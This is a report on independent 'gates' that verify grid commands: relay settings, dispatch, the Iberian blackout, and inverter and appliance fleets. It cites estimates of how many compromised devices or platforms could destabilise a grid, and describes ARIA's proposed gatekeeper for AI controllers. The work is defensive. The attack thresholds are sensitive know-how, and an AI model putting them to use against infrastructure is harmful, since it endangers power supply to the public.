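### Verifying relay settings and logic

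Drozdov, Patil and colleagues applied formal methods to part of this problem in *Formal verification of protection functions for power distribution networks*. They combined control logic with a simplified model of a distribution grid containing a fault, and used a model checker, a program that explores every behaviour of a finite model, to test whether the combined system had the required properties. A requirement might be that a trip always follows a fault. The results were preliminary, and the simplified grid limits what they prove about a real one.

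In *Formal performance analysis of optimal relays-based protection scheme for automated distribution networks*, Ashraf and Hasan (2024) examine relays that use different settings depending on the direction of the current. They argue that such schemes need rigorous verification before installation, and note that analysts traditionally rely on numerical methods and simulation.

Manufacturers' secrecy is another obstacle, because proving how a relay behaves requires a description of its software. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with industrial controllers at the GSI particle accelerator in Germany. Some components had hidden code and depended on timing, so the team built models of them and used those models to verify the program. Engineers could do this for relays, but the proof would depend on whether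 the model matched the manufacturer's code. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by supplying its own proof.

### Devices that checked each other's commands

A project led by the equipment maker ABB came fairly close to a gate inside a working substation. It aimed to stop commands that were correctly formatted but physically harmful, including commands from insiders. ABB's partners were the University of Illinois and two utilities, Bonneville Power Administration and Ameren Illinois. The project ran from 2013 to 2016 and cost about $3.7 million, of which the US government paid about $2.8 million (Nuqui 2016, *Collaborative Defense of Transmission and Distribution Protection and Control Devices*).

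*Secured control of circuit breakers in a digital substation*, the project's ABB patent, describes a method that predicts the state of the system after a breaker command and blocks the command if any predicted value breaks an operating limit. A proof-gated breaker would also check a command's consequences, but here the device does the calculation itself and receives no certificate. The accuracy of its prediction depends on its model and measurements.

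*A Collaborative Defense for Securing Protective Relay Settings* (Nuqui, Hong and colleagues, 2018) describes rules that each relay uses to check whether a neighbour's proposed settings would still coordinate with its own. For instance, a backup relay must wait long enough for the relay nearer the fault to act. An intruder who changed one relay would have to get past the others' checks, but one who controlled several might give them settings that were consistent with each other and still wrong for the grid.

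In *Cyber Attack Resilient Distance Protection and Circuit Breaker Control for Digital Substations*, Hong, Nuqui and colleagues (2019) tested these ideas by connecting real relays to a real-time grid simulator and running several kinds of simulated intrusion. They also tried to detect false measurements by comparing the brief electrical disturbances that faults produce.

After the laboratory work, the engineers demonstrated the system at Ameren Illinois in March 2016 and at Bonneville in May. They used many space heaters to imitate a fault on a live test circuit. One of the main difficulties was speed, which they addressed with fast authentication codes and a method that detects faults in less than a cycle. Another was putting the checks inside commercial relays, so they ran them on separate computers connected to the relays. The algorithm that lets devices agree on a decision had worked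 only in simulation, according to the University of Illinois' *About CODEF*.

In *Cyber Security for Power Grids*, Nuqui (2019) says the tests suggest the functions are feasible and ready for field conditions. This is ABB's assessment of its own work, and neither of his presentations gives the delays or the number of legitimate commands the system blocked. A utility would need both figures before letting such a system refuse a breaker command, and especially strong evidence before letting it refuse a trip.

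## Can control-room and dispatch commands be gated?

A control room has far more time to check a command than a relay does. Its fastest routine commands go out every few seconds, and many others can wait for minutes. The harder problems are deciding what the specification should permit in an emergency and building a model that matches the grid.

### How often commands go out

Automatic generation control adjusts selected plants every few seconds to correct small imbalances. In simplified form, each control area calculates

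error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − normal frequency),

where β is the area's share of the correction, in megawatts per hertz. A positive error means the area is generating too much. Suppose it exports 50 MW more than scheduled while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, and β is 1,000. The error is 50 − 20 = 30, so the area's plants should reduce their output by 30 MW even though the grid as a whole is short of power. A gate at one plant that measured only the frequency would mistake this correct command for a harmful one.

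Engineers could avoid producing a new proof every few seconds by certifying a range of outputs for each plant. A plant scheduled to produce 400 MW might have a certificate for any output from 370 to 430 MW, changing by at most 10 MW a minute, for the next five minutes. The gate then only has to check that each command stays within those limits. The proof must cover every combination of outputs that the plants' ranges allow, because an intruder could raise ten plants in the north by 30 MW each and lower ten in the south by the same amount. Generation would still match demand, but an extra 300 MW would flow across the lines between the two regions.

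Market dispatch is slower. In the organised US markets, software recalculates plants' schedules about every five minutes to find the cheapest combination that meets demand. It already rejects combinations that would overload a line, either now or after the loss of another element. But the same system both computes and approves the schedule, so if someone enters the wrong rating for a line, it will produce a bad schedule and then approve it.

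An independent gate could be much simpler than the dispatch software, since it wouldn't have to find the cheapest schedule. It would only recalculate the flows for the schedule it received and compare them with the limits. It would need its own copy of the line ratings, maintained by different people, or it would repeat any error in the dispatch software's copy. It also wouldn't protect customers from higher bills, because an intruder could order an expensive schedule that stays within every limit.

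Operators' switching commands are irregular. Engineers usually study a planned outage well in advance, and a gate would add a final check against the latest measurements. The delay from this check would matter mainly when an operator was trying to relieve an overloaded line.

### A gate with a fallback

An independent gate for these commands could work like this:

1. A dispatcher, a scheduling program or an AI system proposes a command. A prover attaches a certificate that states which grid conditions it covers and when it expires.
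2. The gate collects fresh measurements over its own connection to protected meters and confirms that the grid is within the certified conditions.
3. The gate checks the proof and confirms that the command doesn't conflict with another that it has already approved.
4. If everything passes, the gate signs the command. The equipment accepts only commands with the gate's signature.
5. If anything fails, the gate refuses the command and alerts the operator. Equipment that needs regular instructions switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified beforehand.

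A breaker's fallback is usually to stay in its present position. A plant or battery can follow its last approved schedule for a few minutes, but the schedule becomes less accurate as demand changes. If demand rises by 50 MW a minute, the gap is 500 MW after ten minutes. The fallback controller therefore has to respond to grid conditions. A battery's controller could discharge when the frequency is low and charge when it is high, in proportion to how far the frequency is from its normal value. That rule is short enough to verify thoroughly, though it ignores prices and would earn the owner less.

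The gate has to refuse commands early enough that the fallback controller can still work. Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW, and the fallback controller needs enough energy for 15 minutes at full power, or 25 megawatt-hours (MWh). Discharging at full power for five minutes uses another 8.3 MWh, so the gate should approve that command only if the battery holds at least 33.3 MWh. If the battery held 30 MWh, the command would break no limit while it ran, but it would leave 21.7 MWh, which is less than the fallback might need.

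### Predicting what a command will do

The closest experiments check commands by calculation rather than by proof. *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that reads SCADA messages, works out which breakers they would open and calculates the resulting power flows. One program monitors the control centre's network. Others in the substations report what the sensors measure and which commands reach the breakers, so the system can detect messages someone has altered on the way. The design assumes the sensors are trustworthy.

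Researchers simulated attacks on three small test grids and on a 2,736-bus model of the Polish network. On the Polish model, opening ten lines at random seldom caused an overload. But when the attacker chose lines already carrying more than 70% of their limit, opening three caused an overload in over 90% of attempts. An N-1 check made beforehand gives no protection against this kind of attack.

A full AC power flow calculation took about 600 milliseconds on the Polish model. DC power flow was much faster, but it missed 20% of the dangerous commands on the 30-bus grid. Lin and colleagues shortened the AC calculation by starting it from the grid's last known state and stopping it after two to four rounds. Their version took less than 200 milliseconds on the Polish model with an ordinary quad-core computer. It missed 0.01% of dangerous commands on average, and its false-alarm rate was 0.78%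 on the worst of the four grids.

Those rates measure how well the quick calculation agrees with the full one, not how well either agrees with a real grid. Wrong line data would make both calculations wrong. The simulated traffic included a switching command every 100 seconds on average. At that pace, even a false-alarm rate of 0.78% would mean about seven false alarms a day. Routine switching might produce fewer, and Lin and colleagues found none on the Polish model.

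Their system lets the breaker open at once while it calculates the effect. If the calculation predicts an overload, the relay's ordinary reclosing function closes the breaker again about half a second later. Counting the time the relay takes to act, the calculation has up to 667 milliseconds. They considered holding commands back until the calculation finished, but thought it would be very difficult because it would mean intercepting every normal operation.

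This avoids delaying legitimate commands, but reclosing can be dangerous too. If the breaker was the only connection for the generator in the Aurora example, the generator would get 135 degrees ahead of the grid in half a second, close to the 120 degrees at which reclosing strains the shaft most. A synchronism check would prevent the damage by blocking the reclosing, but then the intruder's command would have succeeded in disconnecting the generator.

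The calculation also covers only the state in which the grid settles. *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses* (Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer) identifies several cases in which that state looked harmless but the grid oscillated outside its permitted range before settling.

### AI in the control room

Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. A gate wouldn't block a forecast, since a forecast isn't a command, but a prover might rely on one when choosing which conditions a certificate should cover. If the forecast is too low, fresh measurements may expose the error before the command runs, but not if demand stays within the certified range until an hour after a line has gone out of service.

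AI that recommends a switching plan raises few new problems for a gate, since the plan still needs a valid proof. If a neural network controls equipment directly, the gate could check each command, or engineers could try to prove in advance that the network will never issue a forbidden one.

A small example shows why that is difficult. Suppose a network decides how many megawatts of reserve to hold by calculating

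200 × max(0, d) + 200 × max(0, −d),

where d is a forecast error between −0.5 and 0.5 gigawatts. A quick verifier finds that each term is at most 100 and adds them, giving an upper limit of 200 MW. The true maximum is 100 MW, because the two terms are never positive at once. If the specification allowed 150 MW, the quick verifier would reject a safe network. A slower verifier can consider positive and negative errors separately and get the right answer. But each unit of this type can double the number of cases, and 50 of them could produce about a million billion.

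Better algorithms can rule out most cases without examining each one. But as with the 500-bus South Carolina model, a proof about the network's output would not be a proof about the grid.

### ARIA's change of plan

The British agency ARIA intended to test something close to a gate for grid dispatch. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" built with the help of advanced AI. Some AI models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and others would search for proofs that the probability of an unsafe outcome is below a set limit. Developers would also turn a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify. Dalrymple named balancing electricity grids as one possible demonstration, alongside supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

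SAGEflex, a related project at Oxford, studies how to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to act together. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, system operators and the companies that control such devices haven't adopted the technique because it has no safety guarantees. The researchers planned a set of test problems and a software platform, which they would then extend to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

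PSAL Oxford lists two main results from 2026. One is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and the other shows that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power. Both could be useful to a grid operator, but neither description mentions a proof or a gate.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that in late 2025 the agency turned away from the programme's planned machine-learning work and later shifted the applications work towards cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a second funding call for cyber-physical systems, which include the grid, but let existing projects run to completion. The cancelled machine-learning work had a budget of £18 million, according to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

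ARIA says it made the change because advanced AI improved faster than it had expected. It decided that a broad set of verification tools for any advanced AI to use would achieve more than specialised AI systems. So the change doesn't show that gating the grid is unworkable, and ARIA still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration. But most of the new effort is going elsewhere. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, and a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs opened in September 2026. That work might produce a trustworthy signature checker or proof checker for a gate, but it is less likely to produce a model of the grid.

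### When cutting customers off is the safe action

Operators sometimes have to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. Suppose demand is 20,000 MW and generators can supply only 19,000 MW. Disconnecting 5% of demand restores the balance. Otherwise, everyone may lose power.

The specification could permit such a disconnection if the prover shows that the grid would otherwise break a critical limit, and that the load disconnected is not much larger than the shortfall. This might work for shedding that operators order a few minutes ahead. But automatic load shedding has to act within a fraction of a second once the frequency falls to a preset level, so it would have to bypass the gate, like a relay's trip, and engineers would certify its settings in advance.

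The cap on disconnections suggested for the Ukrainian attacks would also need an exception. Frequency is a good trigger because every substation can measure it locally, and an intruder can't change it just by falsifying messages. On a European grid, the gate might lift the cap once its own instrument measured less than 49.2 hertz. A frequency trigger wouldn't help operators who needed to relieve overloaded lines, as in Ohio in 2003, because the frequency can be normal while a line is dangerously hot. In that case, the gate would need trusted measurements from the line, or operators would need a way to override it.

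### Would a gate have prevented the Iberian blackout?

A gate could also catch operators' mistakes, so the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a useful test even though nobody seems to have attacked the grid. The Government of Spain's *Council of Ministers* (2025) reports that a government investigation found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, concluded that many interacting factors caused it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

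In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage oscillated in two episodes of a few minutes each. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes how the Spanish operator responded. The response had side effects because reactors, which are coils, lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and a lightly loaded line absorbs less reactive power than a heavily loaded one.

| Measure against the oscillations | Side effect |
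|---|---|
| Reconnecting ten transmission lines | The other lines carried less, so voltages rose |
| Reducing exports to France | Less power crossed Spain, so voltages rose |
| Disconnecting some reactors | Less equipment absorbed reactive power, so voltages rose |
| Setting the direct-current link to France to constant power | Spain kept exporting over the link after its own plants began to trip |

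The measures damped the oscillations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, notes that voltages rose but stayed within the operating range. A gate that compared each command's immediate result with the voltage limits would therefore have approved the measures.

From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as output fell, and the voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected because their protection systems detected that the voltage was too high. Each disconnection further reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage again. The first large group of plants disconnected at 12:32:57, and the last link to the rest of Europe opened 27 seconds later.

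A check of what might happen next could have blocked some of the earlier commands, but only with a more accurate model than the operator had. Some plants' protection tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Operators could hardly monitor the small rooftop solar systems that were also disconnecting. Bialek writes that the panel couldn't establish why most of the plants in the third large group tripped, even with months to investigate. A prover using the official settings could have produced a valid proof that plants would stay connected at voltages where they actually tripped.

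The specification could have required a larger safety margin to allow for such errors. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel's simulations indicate that more reserve for controlling reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But by noon it was late to impose that requirement. Refusing the operator's measures would have left the oscillations undamped without creating any reserve.

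Checking the plan for which plants would run that day would have been more useful. Only ten conventional plants were providing voltage control, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar power was. Checking protection settings might also have found the plants that were set to trip too early.

Gating individual commands might have helped in one way, by limiting how fast a dispatch command could change a plant's output. The panel recommends making these changes smoother. But a gate can only check commands that are sent, and some needed commands never were. At 12:32, 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was disconnected, and operators ran out of time to connect it manually. The panel also recommends that these reactors switch automatically.

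The blackout also exposed a weakness in load shedding. As the frequency fell, automatic equipment disconnected customers in both countries as designed. This made the voltage problem worse, because it removed loads that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding wouldn't have prevented the blackout. But the case shows that a certificate for load shedding has to cover voltage as well as frequency.

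### Overrides and telephoned instructions

Operators need a way to act when a gate wrongly refuses a command. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, the operator turns detection off, sends the command again and turns detection back on. An intruder's commands would also get through while detection is off. A safer override would approve one named command for a few minutes while the gate keeps checking all others. The key for approving overrides should be on a separate device, since the intruders in Ukraine in 2015 could have used any key stored on the dispatchers' workstations.

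Requiring a second person to confirm an override would make it harder to misuse, but in a cascade as fast as the Iberian one, nobody would have time to find a colleague. If the gate wrongly refused seven commands a day, staff would soon override it out of habit, and they might also override its refusal of an intruder's command.

Operators also give instructions by telephone, such as asking a plant to start a generator. The plant's staff then operate the equipment, so the command never passes through a gate in the control centre. One solution is for that gate to check the instruction first and issue a short code, which the operator reads out and the plant's staff enter into their equipment. The code would be valid only for that plant and that instruction, and only for a few minutes. A caller imitating the operator's voice would still need the code, and a guess at an eight-digit code would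 have a one in 100 million chance of being right.

Telephones can fail as well. During the April 2025 power restoration, voice systems broke down at some distribution companies and power plants, though not at the transmission operators. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends that grid operators and key plants have at least 24 hours of backup for voice calls and measurements, independent of public networks. A gate and the meters it depends on would need backup power for at least as long. If the backup power ran out, crews could still close breakers by hand, protected by interlocks and synchronism checks that work inside the substation.

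## Can millions of inverters and smart devices be gated?

A growing share of the grid's power passes through equipment outside any control room, such as solar inverters, batteries, car chargers, air conditioners and water heaters. An inverter is the electronic converter that connects solar panels or a battery to the grid. One home inverter is too small to matter to the grid, but a single company may command hundreds of thousands of them over the internet. For these devices, simple built-in limits would probably protect the grid better than proofs about individual commands.

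### How many devices there are and who commands them

Solar statistics usually give gigawatts rather than numbers of inverters. Europe had 338 GW of solar power at the end of 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. If only a tenth of that were on homes with 5-kilowatt inverters, there would be nearly 7 million of them. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* lists about 28 GW of grid batteries in Texas and 6.8 GW, across roughly 1,400 units, in Great Britain. The International Energy Agency counted more than 5 million public electric-vehicle charging points worldwide at the end of 2024.

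Appliances are harder to count because owners don't have to register devices such as thermostats. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) cites an estimate that 17.5 million North American homes had smart thermostats in 2018. If each thermostat controlled two 1-kilowatt air conditioners, those homes could change demand by 35 GW.

Several parties can usually command the same device:

| Who | Usual route | What they can typically do |
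|---|---|---|
| Owner | Phone app, through the manufacturer's cloud | Switch the device on or off, set a schedule |
| Installer | Service account, or a connection on site | Change grid settings such as voltage limits |
| Manufacturer | Its own cloud | Change settings and replace the firmware |
| Aggregator, which runs many devices as one resource | Its own platform, often through the manufacturer's cloud | Change the power of a whole fleet |
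| Utility | A direct link, or a request to the aggregator | Limit output or disconnect the device |

The manufacturer's route is the most powerful, because new firmware can change how the device treats every later command. Sandia National Laboratories (2026), a US government research centre, describes a scenario in which a malicious software update reaches batteries through a supplier's cloud. TechCentral's article notes that utilities typically put a firewall between their inverters and the manufacturer. Most homes have only an ordinary internet router.

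Cutting these connections would be expensive. PSAL Oxford cites an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible use of such devices could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040. The devices can only be used flexibly if someone can send them instructions.

### What IEEE 1547 and IEEE 2030.5 require

IEEE 1547 is the main North American standard for connecting solar inverters, batteries and other small generators to local networks. Its 2018 edition requires them to stay connected through brief disturbances, help regulate voltage and adjust their output when the grid frequency deviates from normal. They also need a communication port that supports at least one of three listed protocols.

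Through that port, a utility can order a device to reduce its output, normally within 30 seconds, or to disconnect within two seconds. The standard makes devices return to service gradually after an outage, over about five minutes by default, but it doesn't limit how fast they can shut down on command. It requires devices to support remote disconnection but doesn't require any check on how many someone disconnects at once.

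It also leaves cybersecurity to other documents and to agreements between the parties. It doesn't cover air conditioners or ordinary car chargers, because they only consume power. Most of these devices are also too small to fall under the federal reliability standards.

IEEE 2030.5, one of the three protocols, encrypts messages and uses digital certificates to establish who is at each end, much as a secure website does. These certificates don't prove that a command is safe. A command can include a start time, a duration and a random delay, and the device can return to default settings when the command expires. The random delay prevents accidental surges, but an intruder at the sending end can set it to zero.

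California made IEEE 2030.5 the default protocol for its inverter rules. The state's implementation guide covers the link between the utility and an aggregator, but lets the aggregator choose how to communicate with the devices. An inverter may therefore be unable to verify that a command came from the utility.

### When do small devices matter?

By the same swing equation as in the Aurora example, the frequency of a grid that suddenly loses power starts to fall at a rate of

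f × lost power / (2 × stored energy),

where f is the normal frequency and the stored energy is the energy of all the spinning generators and motors. At 50 hertz, with 120 gigawatt-seconds stored, losing 1.8 GW makes the frequency fall by

50 × 1.8 / (2 × 120) = 0.375 hertz per second.

How far the frequency falls depends on how quickly reserves respond. If they increase steadily and replace all the lost power after T seconds, the frequency drops by 0.375 × T / 2 hertz. It falls to 49.25 hertz if T is 4 seconds and to about 48.7 hertz if T is 7 seconds, which is below the 48.8 hertz at which British equipment starts to disconnect customers automatically.

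A sudden rise in demand has the same initial effect as a loss of generation, so many kinds of device could cause a 1.8 GW change:

| Sudden change | Change per device | Devices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Home inverters at full output switch off | 5 kW | 360,000 |
| Electric water heaters switch on | 5 kW | 360,000 |
| Home car chargers switch on | 7 kW | about 257,000 |
| Air conditioners switch on | 1 kW | 1.8 million |
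| 1 MW batteries go from idle to full charging | 1 MW | 1,800 |
| 1 MW batteries go from full discharging to full charging | 2 MW | 900 |

If one or a few control platforms could command the inverters in 360,000 homes, an intruder could take over all of them through those platforms instead of breaking into each home separately.

A gate that checked commands one at a time would approve all 360,000, because a single home inverter switching off changes the frequency by only about a millionth of a hertz per second. The specification has to cover their combined effect, as with the cap on disconnected customers.

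### Simulated attacks through household appliances

Soltan, Mittal and Poor at Princeton simulated an intruder who switches large numbers of internet-connected appliances on or off together. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the load. In a nine-bus model, a 30% rise made every generator disconnect. They also found that an attack could be profitable without causing a blackout, because a 5% rise at peak hours increased the cost of generation by 20%.

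A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. Their model covered more of the grid's protection, including automatic load shedding and the time relays take to trip.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 822,000 | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 hertz, and no protection operates |
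| Up 10% | Over 8 million | Automatic equipment disconnects 5% of the load, and no further lines overload |
| Up 30% | About 24 million | The worst-affected areas lose 25% of their load, and regions drift to different frequencies |
| Down 30% | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency then returns close to 60 hertz |

They also tried raising demand and then lowering it sharply as the grid recovered. The frequency rose to 61.7 hertz, just below the 61.8 hertz at which generators disconnect immediately. Repeating the cycle could use up the load available for automatic disconnection, but each round would also disconnect some of the intruder's own devices.

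The studies differ most on the 1% result. Huang and colleagues point out that operators already prepare for larger shocks. In Texas, 1% of peak demand was about 700 MW, while operators kept at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units failed together. They concluded that the Polish model had not satisfied the N-1 rule to begin with. This objection is persuasive because such a grid is already in danger without an attack.

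The other major difference is how the models treat overloaded lines. The Princeton simulation removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating. In the later model, an overcurrent relay doesn't trip below twice the line's limit, and at three times the limit it trips after about 0.9 seconds. Real relays allow some overload, but a line at 120% of its rating can still sag into a tree if nobody reduces its load, as lines did in Ohio in 2003. The later study's frequency simulations covered only about half a minute, so they couldn't show whether operators would reduce the load on such lines in time.

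Huang and colleagues also assumed that every relay works as intended and that the compromised appliances are spread evenly over the grid. They left attacks concentrated in one area for future work. Their results make a total blackout from a small number of appliances look unlikely, but disconnecting 5% of that grid's load would still cut power to customers using about 4 GW.

### The battery-fleet estimates of 2026

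Large batteries reach the same total with far fewer devices, and they can switch from full charging to full discharging in under a second. In September 2026, Help Net Security examined estimates from Centrii, a London security company. Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, said an intruder would need 1,500 battery units (5.4% of the fleet) to destabilise the Texas grid and 400 units (about 29%) to destabilise Great Britain's.

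In the same research, Centrii also estimates that 11 to 21 compromised 2 MW units could destabilise a regional grid. It extrapolated this from a 2025 study by Afzal and colleagues, who found that an attack using 15% of a battery fleet's power could push frequency outside normal limits. As Help Net Security notes, Centrii doesn't reconcile this estimate with the 1,500 units for Texas. Even 21 units would total only 42 MW, which might matter on a small isolated grid but is less than 2% of the reserve that Texas held in 2019.

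Even the larger Texas figure looks low. Centrii puts the fleet at about 28,000 units of 1 MW each, so 1,500 units are 1.5 GW. If they all stopped discharging, Texas would lose less than the 2.7 GW it is already prepared to lose. If they went from full discharging to full charging, the change would be 3 GW, slightly above 2.7 GW but well below the 8.2 GW that Huang and colleagues simulated on a grid with similar protection.

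The British estimate is more plausible as a threshold for trouble. Britain's grid has to survive a sudden loss of 1.32 GW without leaving its legal frequency limits, and up to 1.8 GW in rarer events, while 400 units of the fleet's average size come to about 1.9 GW. But Centrii's modelled result is a national blackout affecting 67 million people. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost almost 1.9 GW of generation after a lightning strike, and the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Automatic equipment disconnected about a million customers, and the rest of the country kept its power. A coordinated attack might do more damage because it could continue after the first shock. But the 2019 event shows that losing this much power doesn't by itself bring down the whole grid.

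Centrii also put the chance of at least one major attack by 2031 at 92.1%. That figure comes from 10,000 simulation runs that assume certain rates of compromise, a 15% annual improvement in attackers' abilities, and growth in storage. No such attack has happened yet, so these assumptions are hard to check. Mandatory security certification and quarterly drills would lower the figure to 61.4%, but that estimate also depends on the assumptions. Centrii sells security for such sites, so it has an interest in high estimates.

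A few companies dispatch batteries for many owners, and some of these companies control hundreds of megawatts. Narezzi therefore suggests tracking the smallest number of platforms whose combined capacity exceeds the loss the grid can absorb. This measure is more useful than the unit counts.

### Undocumented radios in inverters

A gate on the official command route can't stop commands that reach a device through a hidden second route. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters's sources said the devices could be used to get around firewalls.

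The public evidence is thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who didn't identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. In *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025), pv magazine said it couldn't verify them. An undocumented radio may also have a harmless purpose, such as maintenance. The US energy department told Reuters that such functions might not reflect malicious intent, but that buyers needed to know about them.

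The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called "distorting and smearing" China's achievements in infrastructure. Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, declined to comment.

Manufacturers already have considerable control through documented connections, so the concern doesn't depend entirely on hidden radios. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade group whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, estimated that Chinese-made inverters connect over 200 GW of Europe's solar power. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption. That is at most 2% of the 200 GW, and roughly the sudden loss that the continental European grid is designed to survive.

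### Restrictions in force in 2026

Lithuania bars suppliers from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Existing sites had until May 2026 to comply. The law doesn't cover home systems, which are far below the threshold.

The United States restricts the sale of equipment instead. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of equipment that poses a security risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for sale. One of the government's stated reasons was that foreign firms could turn inverters off remotely. The FCC revised the rule on 20 August to clarify that it applies to wired as well as wireless connections, and to limit it to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid.

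Models authorised before the listing may still be imported and sold, according to Morrison Foerster's legal briefing *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Inverters already on roofs stay connected. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but Stoel Rives' legal briefing *It Happened* notes that getting one depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security. GE Grid Solutions received the first exemption for inverters, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026).

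ESS News' *Chinese inverter and BESS makers stress compliance as US restrictions widen* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers responded cautiously and tried to separate the effect on existing business from the effect on future products. The Chinese embassy said it opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security (Ma, 2026, *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*, in the state-run Global Times).

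The US rule may reduce the influence of foreign manufacturers over time, but it doesn't limit what anyone can command an inverter to do. An intruder who takes over an American company's cloud can still switch off every inverter connected to it. The rule could also make a gate harder to add. Stoel Rives notes that the FCC waived its restriction on modifying listed models for software changes but not for hardware changes, so a foreign manufacturer might need an exemption before adding a separate safety chip to an existing model.

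### A gate in every device

The most direct approach would put a full gate in each inverter, charger and appliance. Each device would need data on the state of the grid and on what every other device was about to do. PSAL Oxford describes central dispatch of millions of home devices as infeasible because of the computing and communication involved, and producing a fresh certificate for each device would probably be infeasible for the same reason. Devices also lose their internet connections often, and one that had missed an update would have to reject every command.

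It makes more sense for the device to check only a signature and an expiry time, and to leave the calculation to a gate elsewhere. Manufacturers could add that check to many existing devices through a software update. But as with the RTUs in Poland, the check is safest in separate hardware. Inverters commonly last ten years or more, so a hardware requirement for new models would take at least a decade to reach most of the fleet.

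### A gate on the aggregator's platform

An aggregator's platform already has a list of its devices and their planned output. A gate there could work as follows:

1. The platform submits a batch of commands with the time at which each takes effect.
2. The gate adds up the changes for each second, including those from schedules sent earlier.
3. It compares the total with the platform's allowance, and the regional totals with the room on nearby lines.
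4. It signs the batch if everything fits, and the devices accept only signed batches.

Adding up a million numbers takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds. The regional check can use the same lists of weights as other line-flow certificates, so a proof about the grid is most practical at this level. The regional check would also cost much less than securing every site. Centrii estimates that bringing Britain's batteries to a common industrial security standard would cost £400 million to £1 billion, according to SecurityBrief UK. That is roughly £290,000 to £710,000 per unit.

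The allowances must be small enough that no single platform can cause a larger sudden change in power than the grid can absorb. This applies the N-1 rule to control platforms. In Britain, where the limit is 1,320 MW, one platform should control at most 660 MW of batteries if each can go from full charging to full discharging. A fleet of 6.8 GW would then need at least 11 platforms. A platform could control more if a gate reliably limited sudden changes, but regulators would have to trust the gate.

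An intruder could bypass the platform's gate through the manufacturer's cloud or an installer's account. Having eleven aggregators also offers little protection if most of their batteries run the same manufacturer's firmware. If intruders took over several platforms, they could keep each one within its own allowance and still exceed the grid's limit, unless the allowances added up to no more than that limit.

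### Fixed limits that no remote command can change

The remaining option is a rule inside each device that limits how far and how fast a remote command can change its power. Suppose a grid can absorb a sudden change of 1,320 MW and has ten million devices of 5 kilowatts each. If a remote command can change each device's power by at most 132 watts at once, the sudden change from all ten million can't exceed 1,320 MW. Engineers can prove this limit for the whole fleet with one multiplication before the devices leave the factory, and it applies no matter who sends the commands.

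After that first step, the device would change its power gradually. If going from full power to zero took 15 minutes, an intruder with 360,000 inverters could remove only 2 MW per second, and operators would have time to bring in other plants. Rate limits therefore protect well against an intruder who controls part of a fleet. But an intruder with all ten million inverters could remove about 56 MW per second, or over 3 GW in the first minute, which would soon exhaust the reserves.

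A random delay has a similar effect and is simpler to build. Britain already requires one in new home car chargers, which by default wait up to ten minutes before responding to a scheduled change. The delay is meant to stop thousands of chargers from starting together when a cheap tariff begins. To stop an intruder as well, it would have to be in hardware that new firmware couldn't alter.

Batteries need an exception, because grid operators pay them to respond to frequency changes almost instantly. The device can measure frequency itself, so it could allow a fast change only if

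(change in output) × (frequency − 50) < 0.

When the frequency is low, the battery may increase its output quickly but must reduce it slowly. Narezzi suggests looking for the opposite pattern as a sign of an attack, since a legitimate battery counteracts a disturbance and one controlled by an attacker would worsen it. A local rule could block that pattern as well as detect it. The response would still need a size limit, or a large fleet could push the frequency too far the other way.

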